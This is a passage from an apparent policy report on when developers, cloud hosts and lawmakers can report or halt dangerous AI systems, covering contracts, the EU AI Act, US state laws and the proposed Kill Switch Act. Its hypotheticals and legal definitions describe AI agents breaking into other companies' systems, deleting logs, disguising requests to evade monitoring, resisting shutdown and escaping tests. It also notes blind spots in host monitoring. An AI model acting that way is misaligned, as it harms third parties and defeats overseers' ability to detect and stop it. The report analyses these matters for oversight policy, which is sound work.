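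If a hosted model counts as such a function, the exceptions matter. A model that was helping people attack hospitals would probably be an emergency under any reading. It is less clear whether AWS could skip the notice if tests had shown that a model *could* help with such attacks but nobody had yet used it that way. Google's exception fits that case better, though its terms don't specify whose security must be at risk.

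AWS may end a customer's use of its services immediately if a partner that supplies the technology ends the relationship or requires a change in how AWS provides it. If a developer withdraws a dangerous model, AWS should therefore be free to end customers' use of it without having to judge the model itself.

### What a host can see

A host that rents out computers sees how much computing power a customer uses, how much data the customer moves in and out, and how much the customer owes, but none of this reveals whether a model is dangerous. AWS also promises not to access a customer's content except to maintain or provide its services, or to comply with the law or a binding order.

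Despite these promises, a host can still investigate a suspected breach, though it is harder for the host to notice one in the first place. AWS can require a customer to supply information showing that it complies with the contract, although a customer with something to hide would be the one preparing that evidence. Google reserves the right to review a customer's applications and data when it investigates a potential breach of the use policy.

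Hosts are best at noticing familiar kinds of abuse. Google's examples include stolen credentials, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing. A host may also catch an attack on its own systems, as Hugging Face did in July 2026 when it detected an intrusion. The freight agent would be harder to spot, because from outside its visits look much like those of an ordinary business fetching data from a supplier. The broker's host would probably learn of it from the warehouse company's complaint.

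A host that runs the model as well as the program can look at prompts, the instructions that customers send to the model. Google's monitoring page describes three arrangements. For ordinary Google models, automated tools look for signs of abuse, and Google may log suspicious prompts for up to 90 days. For its designated frontier models, Google may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days. For other companies' Advanced AI, Google logs everything for up to 30 days, although the addendum allows 60. Both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to search these logs.

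Exemptions weaken this monitoring. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separately signed contract, are exempt by default from prompt logging for ordinary Google models and from human review for Google's frontier models. These customers are often large organisations, so Google may have the least insight into some of its biggest users. Some developers also let approved customers opt out of data retention for Advanced AI.

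There are decent reasons for the exemptions. A bank or law firm may be unable to use a service if the host's staff can read its prompts, and logs of confidential prompts are worth stealing. But a host that gives up the right to read them loses most of its chance of discovering that an agent is out of control before somebody complains.

The developer knows the model better than the host does, but the host knows more about the account and the machines around it. Sharing logs with the developer can fill part of this gap, and Anthropic requires it for customers who use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through Google. Hosts can also learn something alarming about a model they sell. Amazon, for example, gave a warning about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

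### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft had announced in May that an earlier review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to lead another review.

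Microsoft read its standard terms as banning the storage of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. It had to interpret them because its general acceptable use policy prohibits broader things, such as breaking the law and violating other people's rights. Nobody had accused the unit of attacking Azure or failing to pay, so the case depended on the customer's stored data, which Microsoft had promised not to look at.

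The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, but didn't open the customer's files. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that these records supported parts of the reporting, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith acknowledged that the journalists had drawn on sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

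Microsoft then disabled some subscriptions held by a unit of the ministry, including certain cloud storage and AI services. It continued its other work for Israel, such as cybersecurity. This partial halt shows that a host can enforce a vague term against a powerful customer without reading the customer's data.

But the process took seven weeks from the first report, and it depended on journalists discovering what Microsoft had missed. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the August story. Business records are also more useful for detecting a customer that stores a growing archive for years than an agent that does its damage over one weekend. Microsoft could see how much storage the ministry was buying, but the freight agent's price lists would add almost nothing to a bill.

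### Amazon and Parler

Amazon had acted much faster in January 2021 against Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. In the weeks before and after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, AWS sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. On 9 January it told Parler that it would suspend the account the next day because it didn't believe Parler could moderate its content effectively. Parler went offline and took more than a month to return with another host.

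Parler sued, arguing among other things that the contract gave it 30 days to remedy a breach before AWS could terminate the account. AWS replied that it had suspended the account, which it could do immediately. On 21 January, federal judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service. She noted that Parler had not denied breaching the agreement, and that the contract allowed AWS to suspend or terminate immediately after a breach.

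The current AWS agreement still allows immediate suspension but, for many breaches, gives the customer 30 days before termination. The delay protects the customer's data and its chance to return, but it helps less if the business has no backup host and loses its users on the first day.

AWS judged Parler's capacity to control harmful posts as well as the posts themselves. AWS's current acceptable use policy, from July 2021, allows it to consider a customer's "ability and willingness" to comply, including the customer's processes for preventing prohibited activity. A host could apply the same test to a company whose agents keep breaking into other people's computers. The host's staff could judge whether the company can control its agents partly by counting how often the break-ins recur after a warning.

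Parler's posts were public, so AWS could read them without opening any private files. The Microsoft reviewers had no public record like this to read, which probably explains some of the difference between AWS's few days and Microsoft's seven weeks. An AI agent's activity is usually more like the Microsoft case, because outsiders see only the part that involves their own systems.

### The hosts' case for narrow clauses

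Hosts have good reasons not to make a general promise to halt dangerous AI. Their customers include hospitals, banks and companies that run entirely on rented machines, and these customers need to know the machines will stay on. Google says it tries not to disrupt customers' critical work when it deals with abuse. A host known for sudden suspensions might also drive customers to a less careful host, or to their own hardware, where no host could halt their systems.

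Hosts are also poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous. Testing whether a model could help with a biological attack takes specialists and access to the model, and the host of a private training run may have neither. Even with good tests, hosts can have a conflict of interest. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and also sell their own models, so if they could declare a model too dangerous to host, they could use that power against competitors. Parler made a similar complaint when it accused Amazon of favouring Twitter, another AWS customer.

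These arguments count more against criteria based on capability than against criteria based on conduct. A host that has records of a login and a credible complaint doesn't need a biologist to tell whether a program logged in to a computer without permission. It could also address much of the concern about continuity by cutting off one program's network access and leaving the rest of the account running.

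AWS already has the legal power to suspend a customer, but its staff could decide that one disputed login is not enough to justify interrupting a paying customer's service.

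## Legal criteria for reporting an incident and ordering a halt

A government can order a halt that the developer and the host both oppose, but only if a law gives it the power. Most laws on advanced AI set criteria only for reporting incidents and leave the company to decide whether to halt a system.

As of December 2026, the European Union and California require frontier developers to report incidents. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. The EU can also restrict or withdraw AI systems, under separate provisions. None of the three states has given its officials such a power, and a bill that would give one to the US federal government is still in committee.

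### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bases its reporting duties on the term "serious incident". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition from Article 3(49), which covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure
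- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough for an incident to count as serious, which is far below the threshold for a catastrophe in the American state laws. But the harm must already have occurred, so an agent that nearly shuts down a power station hasn't caused a serious incident.

The Act uses "serious" for three of the four harms without defining it. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to clarify such terms. The draft treats a disruption to infrastructure as serious if it creates an imminent threat to life or physical safety, and as irreversible if, for example, somebody has to rebuild physical infrastructure. A disruption must meet both conditions, so a six-hour power cut that engineers fully repair would not count as an infrastructure incident. It would still count under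 the first harm if a hospital patient died as a result.

The Commission reads "indirectly" broadly. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a compliance guide, gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by relying on a system's incorrect analysis of medical data. The incident counts because the system's error contributed to the harm, even though the doctor made the final decision. The malfunction can be ordinary. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, examples in the draft guidelines include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime.

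Two articles impose duties based on this definition. Article 73 applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Once a provider finds that its system caused a serious incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused one, it must report the incident to a national authority. The deadline is normally 15 days, but 10 if the incident involved a death and 2 if it involved an infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach of rights.

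Article 73 was originally due to take effect on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). In May, EU legislators agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems until at least December 2027. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until then.

Frontier developers' main reporting duty now is Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Developers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission has told companies that filing a report isn't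 an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

"Without undue delay" is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a developer has to judge how much delay is undue. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI replaces it with deadlines, which are closer to a rule. Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The limit is five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights. Article 3(49) doesn't list these breaches as a harm in their own right.

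### How the EU can restrict or withdraw a system

Neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires a developer to halt a system. A report under Article 73 can still lead to a halt, because the national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days under EU product-safety law, and these can include a recall. The main criteria for ordering a halt are in Articles 79 and 93.

Article 79 of the AI Act gives national authorities power over AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Its threshold comes from product-safety law, where a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose. If the authority investigates and finds that the system breaks the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority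 must itself restrict or ban the system in its country. This power is limited for now, because the authority must find a breach and legislators have postponed many of the requirements that a system could break.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It may also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Although these are called requests, a developer that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these requests since 2 August 2026.

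Under Article 93, the Commission needs a serious and substantiated concern to request safeguards, but oddly, a request for withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would presumably want strong evidence before taking a major model off the European market, and a court could later review its decision. Still, developers can't tell from Article 93 what level of risk would lead to a withdrawal.

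Arnold and Llerena's argument about the purpose of reports implies that a reporting threshold should be lower than a halting threshold. The EU reverses this in one respect, because a developer has to report only after harm has occurred, while the authorities can halt a system because of a risk. The authorities can therefore act early if they know about the risk, but they won't learn about near misses from the incident reports.

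The halting powers also depend on a system being on the market. The terms "withdraw" and "recall" fit poorly with a model that is still in training or that only the developer's own staff use.

### Critical safety incidents in three American states

California acted first, passing the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) in September 2025, and the law took effect in January 2026. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* became law in July 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that many of its requirements start only in 2028, but the duty to report incidents has no such delay.

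All three laws apply to frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A model trained more efficiently could be just as dangerous but fall outside the definition. California's legislators accepted that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may be needed then.

The laws require developers to report any "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

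- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, subject to further conditions.

The threshold for weight theft and loss of control is a single injury, but the threshold for a catastrophic risk is far higher. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without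 meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

If a model acting without supervision carried out a cyberattack that cost a company $900 million but injured nobody, its developer wouldn't have to report the attack as a catastrophic harm. If the model instead broke into 1,000 companies and cost each $2 million, the $2 billion total would be high enough only if all the break-ins counted as one incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the damage.

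The deception category is the only one that doesn't require harm, but it is hard to satisfy because all of its conditions must hold. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

If the agent in the freight case deleted its activity log to hide the copying from the broker, it would have deceived a customer, and the developer wouldn't have to report it. If the agent instead disguised its requests to get past the developer's monitoring, whether the developer had to report it would depend on the condition about catastrophic risk. The developer could argue that a model hiding the theft of some price lists is nowhere near killing 50 people. The state could reply that a model able to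 evade monitoring is more dangerous, whatever it steals. Both readings seem reasonable, and the laws don't specify which one applies.

The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception. A test of hacking ability isn't necessarily designed to do that, so a model that deceived its developer during such a test might still meet the definition.

California's employment law contains a second definition of "critical safety incident". This version, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, covers a wider range of models and also counts property damage caused by stolen weights. It helps determine which employees are protected as whistleblowers. A theft of weights that caused only financial loss could therefore be a critical safety incident under the Labor Code but not one that the developer has to report.

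#### Deadlines and what follows a report

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to the statute as published by Counsel Stack. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, which can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In all three states, the developer must warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

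Officials can review the report and pass it to other agencies, but these laws don't let them order a halt. New York and Illinois do forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

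The laws can also enforce a halt indirectly, because each state can fine a large developer that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer's framework requires it to stop training at a certain level and it carries on, the state's attorney general could seek the fine in court.

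This gives a firm clause only slightly more force than it would have as a voluntary promise. A "large" developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of its revenue for a year. The developer can also rewrite the clause. New York and Illinois require it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but not to obtain anyone's approval.

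### New York's repealed ban on risky releases

New York nearly adopted a legal criterion for halting an AI system. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it in June, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of two specified ways, such as through a biological weapon.

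The ban concerned risk, so the state could have acted before a disaster happened. It also went beyond public releases, because the bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to keep a model off the market and a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation.

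New York removed both the ban and the provision for injunctions when it amended the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the whole of the original article with one close to California's law.

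The amendment also narrowed the reporting criterion. The original bill covered "safety incidents", which included the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of the controls on a model, and a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested. Developers had to report these incidents even if nobody was hurt, as long as there was "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. If someone stole a model's weights but hadn't yet used them, the developer would probably have had to report the theft under the original bill, but not under the amended bill unless one of its other categories applied.

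By removing the ban on releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk", New York gave up its only means of stopping a dangerous release. The uncertainty of that standard was a fair objection to the ban, because a developer would have had to apply it before release without knowing how a court would later read it. A cautious company might have held back a safe model, and a reckless one could have persuaded itself that almost any risk was reasonable. But courts have long experience judging reasonableness in negligence cases, and the state could have published guidance.

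The replacement adds a requirement that large developers send a new state office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before an incident, although the Act would still give them no power to stop it.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the federal government the power that the states lack. Two representatives, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a "covered incident". There are four kinds:

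- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

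The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million are much lower than the state laws' thresholds for a catastrophe, and they apply only to unintended conduct that causes harm. The other kinds of incident have no minimum harm. For example, a model that hid one action from a monitoring system would meet the concealment condition, whereas the state laws also require the deception to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

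Read literally, the loss-of-control condition covers some trivial events. An airline's customer-service AI agent that began giving away free flights to earn better reviews would meet it, because the agent would be pursuing a goal that nobody intended. The bill lists more serious examples, such as a system that subverts monitoring or gains access to its own weights without permission, but doesn't limit the condition to them. The main protection against overreaction is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill therefore gives the Secretary wide discretion over when to act and tries to limit how strong the response is.

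#### Orders and appeals

An order could require a company to suspend particular accounts, end all users' access, stop the model from answering or shut the system down. The bill also requires the department to consider gentler measures when it writes the detailed rules. These include slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The department must also consider the risk of a halt disrupting critical infrastructure.

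These gentler measures come with a lower standard of evidence. The department would consider requiring companies to be *able* to take them when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. But before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and then determine that an incident has occurred. If tests showed that a model already on sale was likely to sabotage its own shutdown, the Secretary apparently could not issue an emergency order until the model tried to do so.

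A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would have 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

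The bill uses the same definition of a covered incident for reporting, and gives the company 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. That is slow for an emergency power. A company that learned on 1 March that its model had resisted a shutdown could wait until 16 March to report it. Until then, the department wouldn't know there was anything to halt unless someone else told it. New York's 72-hour deadline would suit the purpose better.

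#### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud host that earned that much by selling access to another company's model would seem to qualify, but one that only rented machines to the developer probably wouldn't.

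None of the four kinds of incident counts if it occurs during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, or provoking it into misbehaving, to find its weaknesses. The exclusion makes sense when a model resists shutdown in a sealed test environment, because the test is meant to detect that behaviour, but it makes less sense if the model escapes that environment. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the July breach at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

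The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so one could argue that the exclusion ends when the model escapes. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. The bill would settle the matter if it stated that an incident counts once it affects anyone outside the test.

#### The bill's prospects

At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in January, when he will join the House Democratic leadership. In September the Senate blocked a different proposal, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Kennedy had sought to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The result is therefore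 weak evidence of how a majority would vote on either bill.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could change the reporting criteria. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in areas that include incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, has since proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but hasn't published revised bill text.

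### NIST's advice to stop at "unacceptable" risk

In 2023, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks that includes a very broad criterion for halting. NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system that presents "unacceptable negative risk levels" until they can manage the risks sufficiently. Its examples include severe harm that is already occurring, imminent significant harm and catastrophic risks.

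NIST's guidance on halting covers development, which the EU's halting powers largely don't, and it doesn't require anyone to wait for harm. But like the Seoul commitments, it leaves others to define what risk is unacceptable. NIST expects risk tolerance to vary with the organisation, the use and the law.

### Legislators' reasons for high thresholds

California's legislators chose a high threshold partly because they wanted a modest law. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of an early version called it a "light-touch approach", narrower than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The vetoed bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The new one relied on transparency, and the committee stressed that it didn't prescribe specific standards for companies' safety plans. The early version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 people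 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The legislature later lowered the number of people to 50.

Proportion was another reason. Legislators in California and New York wrote that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and praised the benefits of AI at length. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, similarly spoke of AI's "extraordinary promises" in medicine and science alongside a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks, in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

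Lieu, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, argued in an article that the government had no defined thresholds and "no graduated options" when it used an export-control order in June to take two Anthropic models offline. A written threshold would restrain the government as well as the companies. Under the bill, officials would also have to consider the cost to small businesses when deciding which companies it covers.

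These are better reasons for a high halting threshold than for a high reporting threshold, because filing a confidential report is a small burden for a large company. New York's legislators wrote that reports would keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", yet three of the four categories of reportable incident apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. Many minor reports could overwhelm a small state office, which is a reason for some threshold, but it doesn't justify allowing a company not to report a $900 million cyberattack by its own model.

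### The legal thresholds compared

The harms in the table can be actual or only possible. Where an instrument doesn't require actual harm, the table calls it a risk.

| Instrument | What it measures | Threshold | Stage covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little to apply to before December 2027) | Harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | One death, or harm of the listed kinds | High-risk systems on the EU market | Report, normally within 15 days |
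| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) (in force) | The same harms | The same | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Report "without undue delay" |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 (in force, but many requirements postponed) | Risk to health, safety or fundamental rights | Beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable", plus a breach of the Act | AI systems on the EU market | Authority must require correction, withdrawal or recall |
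| EU AI Act, Article 93 (in force) | Systemic risk, for requests to add safeguards | "Necessary and appropriate" for a withdrawal | General-purpose models on the EU market | Commission may request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| California (in force), New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Injury, catastrophe, or deception of the developer | One injury after weight theft or loss of control; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, for a catastrophe; increased catastrophic risk for deception | Frontier models, including those in internal use | Report within 15 days in California, or 72 hours in the other two |
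| New York's original ban (repealed) | Risk of critical harm | An "unreasonable" risk of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Release and the developer's own use, but not training or testing | No deployment; a court could enforce the ban |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Unintended harm, sabotage of a shutdown, concealment or loss of control | 10 deaths or $100 million for unintended harm; no minimum harm for the others | Systems offered to others, outside structured testing | Report within 15 days; Homeland Security may order a proportionate halt |
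| NIST framework (voluntary) | Any negative risk | "Unacceptable", which NIST leaves others to define | Development and deployment | Advice to stop until the risk is manageable |

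## How differing criteria can leave an incident below every threshold

Developers mostly look at what a model can do, cloud hosts at what a customer does, and legislators at what harm has already happened. A serious incident can therefore meet none of their criteria, as the theft of the price lists did in the freight case.

### How criteria differ

The criteria differ partly in the harms they cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm from a short list of capabilities, such as biological and chemical ones, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers "severe risks" from highly capable models. If an agent stole $10 million from a bank, the bank would want someone to halt it, but the theft alone probably wouldn't meet either company's criterion.

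Even two criteria about the same harm can count it differently. California's law excludes the risk from information that a model provides if the public can already get it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Suppose a rival's model already gives out a pathogen recipe that appears nowhere else. A new Meta model that gave out the same recipe wouldn't "uniquely" enable anything, so it could pass Meta's test, but the risk would still count under California's law.

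Criteria can also set different levels for the same harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) contrasts the original RAISE Act's threshold of 100 deaths with California's 50. A disaster that killed 70 people would have met California's threshold but not New York's. New York amended its law within months to remove this mismatch, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard. But the amendment also narrowed New York's reporting duty, which raised the threshold for reporting an incident.

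When a criterion applies also matters. OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models at its High level and during development for those at its Critical level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. If a High-level model attacked another company's computers during training, neither requirement would clearly apply. California's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to another company mainly for testing, so a developer can do that without publishing the safety report that a release requires.

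Parties with different standards of proof can act at different times on the same facts. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI believed that it had. A criterion that required belief could have delayed the response by up to 25 days. Reporting rules also set different standards. According to act legal, a "reasonable suspicion" that a model caused a death is enough to require a report within 10 days under the EU's code of practice. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois requires grounds for a "reasonable belief". A 30 percent chance that a model had caused a death might justify suspicion but probably not belief.

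Finally, some criteria depend on another party's conduct or findings. Besides its promise to delay when it has a significant lead, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and if its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If Anthropic is level with two rivals and one of them can't make that argument, neither promise applies. Anthropic says in its policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

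This dependence can also be circular. If a host halts a model only after a regulator finds it dangerous, and the regulator investigates only after a host reports a halt, neither can act first, even if both are willing.

Criteria can differ even within one company. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI testing organisation METR, lists Amazon and Microsoft among twelve developers with safety policies. Both also host other companies' models, under customer contracts with quite different criteria.

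### The meanings of "unacceptable risk"

In discussions of the EU AI Act, "unacceptable risk" usually means the uses of AI that Article 5 bans, such as inferring employees' emotions at work (with exceptions for medical and safety purposes). Article 5 bans the use itself, so an employer can't make it legal by making the software more accurate or adding safeguards.

In company policies, "unacceptable risk" usually means that too much risk remains after safeguards, so better safeguards can make the risk acceptable. One framework for frontier models, in a copy posted by METR (2025), promises a method for determining when risks "reach unacceptable levels". Google DeepMind (2025) similarly refers to "explicit determinations of risk acceptability".

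So a developer may consider a model that could help someone make a nerve agent an unacceptable risk, even though it isn't on the EU's list of banned uses. The emotion-reading software is on the list, but no developer would pause training over it. A regulator and a developer could both support a commitment to "halt any system that poses an unacceptable risk" while disagreeing about nearly every system it covered.

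"Catastrophic risk" also has differing definitions. Under California law, it can mean a risk of $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and notes that it isn't adopting any statutory definition. A $2 billion cyberattack could therefore meet California's definition but not Anthropic's.

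### A $60 million incident

In another invented case, a retailer keeps its shelves stocked using an AI agent that runs on a frontier model sold in Europe and the United States. Over one weekend, the agent uses passwords from old emails to enter six suppliers' ordering systems and cancels other customers' orders so that the retailer's arrive first. Each supplier loses $10 million in spoiled goods and lost sales, for a total of $60 million. Nobody is hurt, and the agent doesn't hide its actions.

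The table applies each criterion to these facts, as if the developer or host in question had supplied the model or the computers.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | No | Using old passwords doesn't show that the model can break into well-defended systems |
| Anthropic's promise to delay | No | The losses don't show a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Google DeepMind's rule on release | No | The model is already on sale, and the incident reveals no new critical capability |
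| Meta's promise to stop | No | The incident isn't one of Meta's catastrophic scenarios |
| xAI's possible shutdown | Arguable | The agent might do something much worse if it keeps running |
| AWS's suspension clause | Yes, but a halt is optional | The agent is a security risk to third parties |
| Google Cloud's suspension clause | Yes, but a halt is optional | The break-ins violate its use policy, though Google may have to wait 24 hours |
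| EU duty to report a serious incident | Arguable | Spoiled goods are property, but the Act doesn't define "serious" harm to it |
| EU Article 79 | No | The losses are commercial, not a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights |
| EU Article 93 | Arguable | "Necessary and appropriate" sets no minimum level of risk |
| California, New York and Illinois reporting laws | No | The damage is below $1 billion, with no injury and no deception of the developer |
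| New York's original reporting duty (repealed) | Arguable | The agent did things nobody requested, but the state would need evidence of an increased risk of critical harm |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Arguable | The damage is below $100 million, but the agent may have pursued an unintended goal |
| NIST's advice (voluntary) | Arguable | Each organisation decides what is "unacceptable" |

The two hosts could suspend the retailer immediately or within about a day, so the incident isn't below every threshold. But neither host has to act, and no criterion in force clearly requires anyone to halt the agent. If each party chose to carry on when in doubt, the agent could legally keep running, and nobody would have to report the incident.

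The $60 million loss alone doesn't require a report under the three states' laws. If a warehouse worker also broke a wrist in the confusion, the laws might require one, because a loss of control that causes even one injury counts. Even if the developer's engineers concluded that the same model could cause a $2 billion attack next month, California's law wouldn't require the company to report that danger. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies don't have to report even a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk under that law.

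Damage spread across several firms is harder to notice. Each supplier sees a $10 million loss and may report it only to its own insurer. The developer or the host could work out that one agent caused all six losses, but probably only if several suppliers complained to it.

### A model of three parties

The parties' uncertainty about an incident's severity matters as well as their thresholds. In a simple model, a developer, a host and a regulator each estimate severity on a numerical scale. An incident of severity 6 should lead to a halt, and one of severity 4 should not. Each estimate is the true severity plus an independent error from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Any party can halt the system alone, and does so if its estimate exceeds its threshold.

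The three thresholds are 7, 7.5 and 8. If the true severity is 6, the first party fails to halt whenever its error is below 1, which has a probability of 0.841. The errors of the other two must stay below 1.5 and 2, with probabilities of 0.933 and 0.977. The chance that nobody halts is

0.841 × 0.933 × 0.977 ≈ 0.77,

or about 77 percent.

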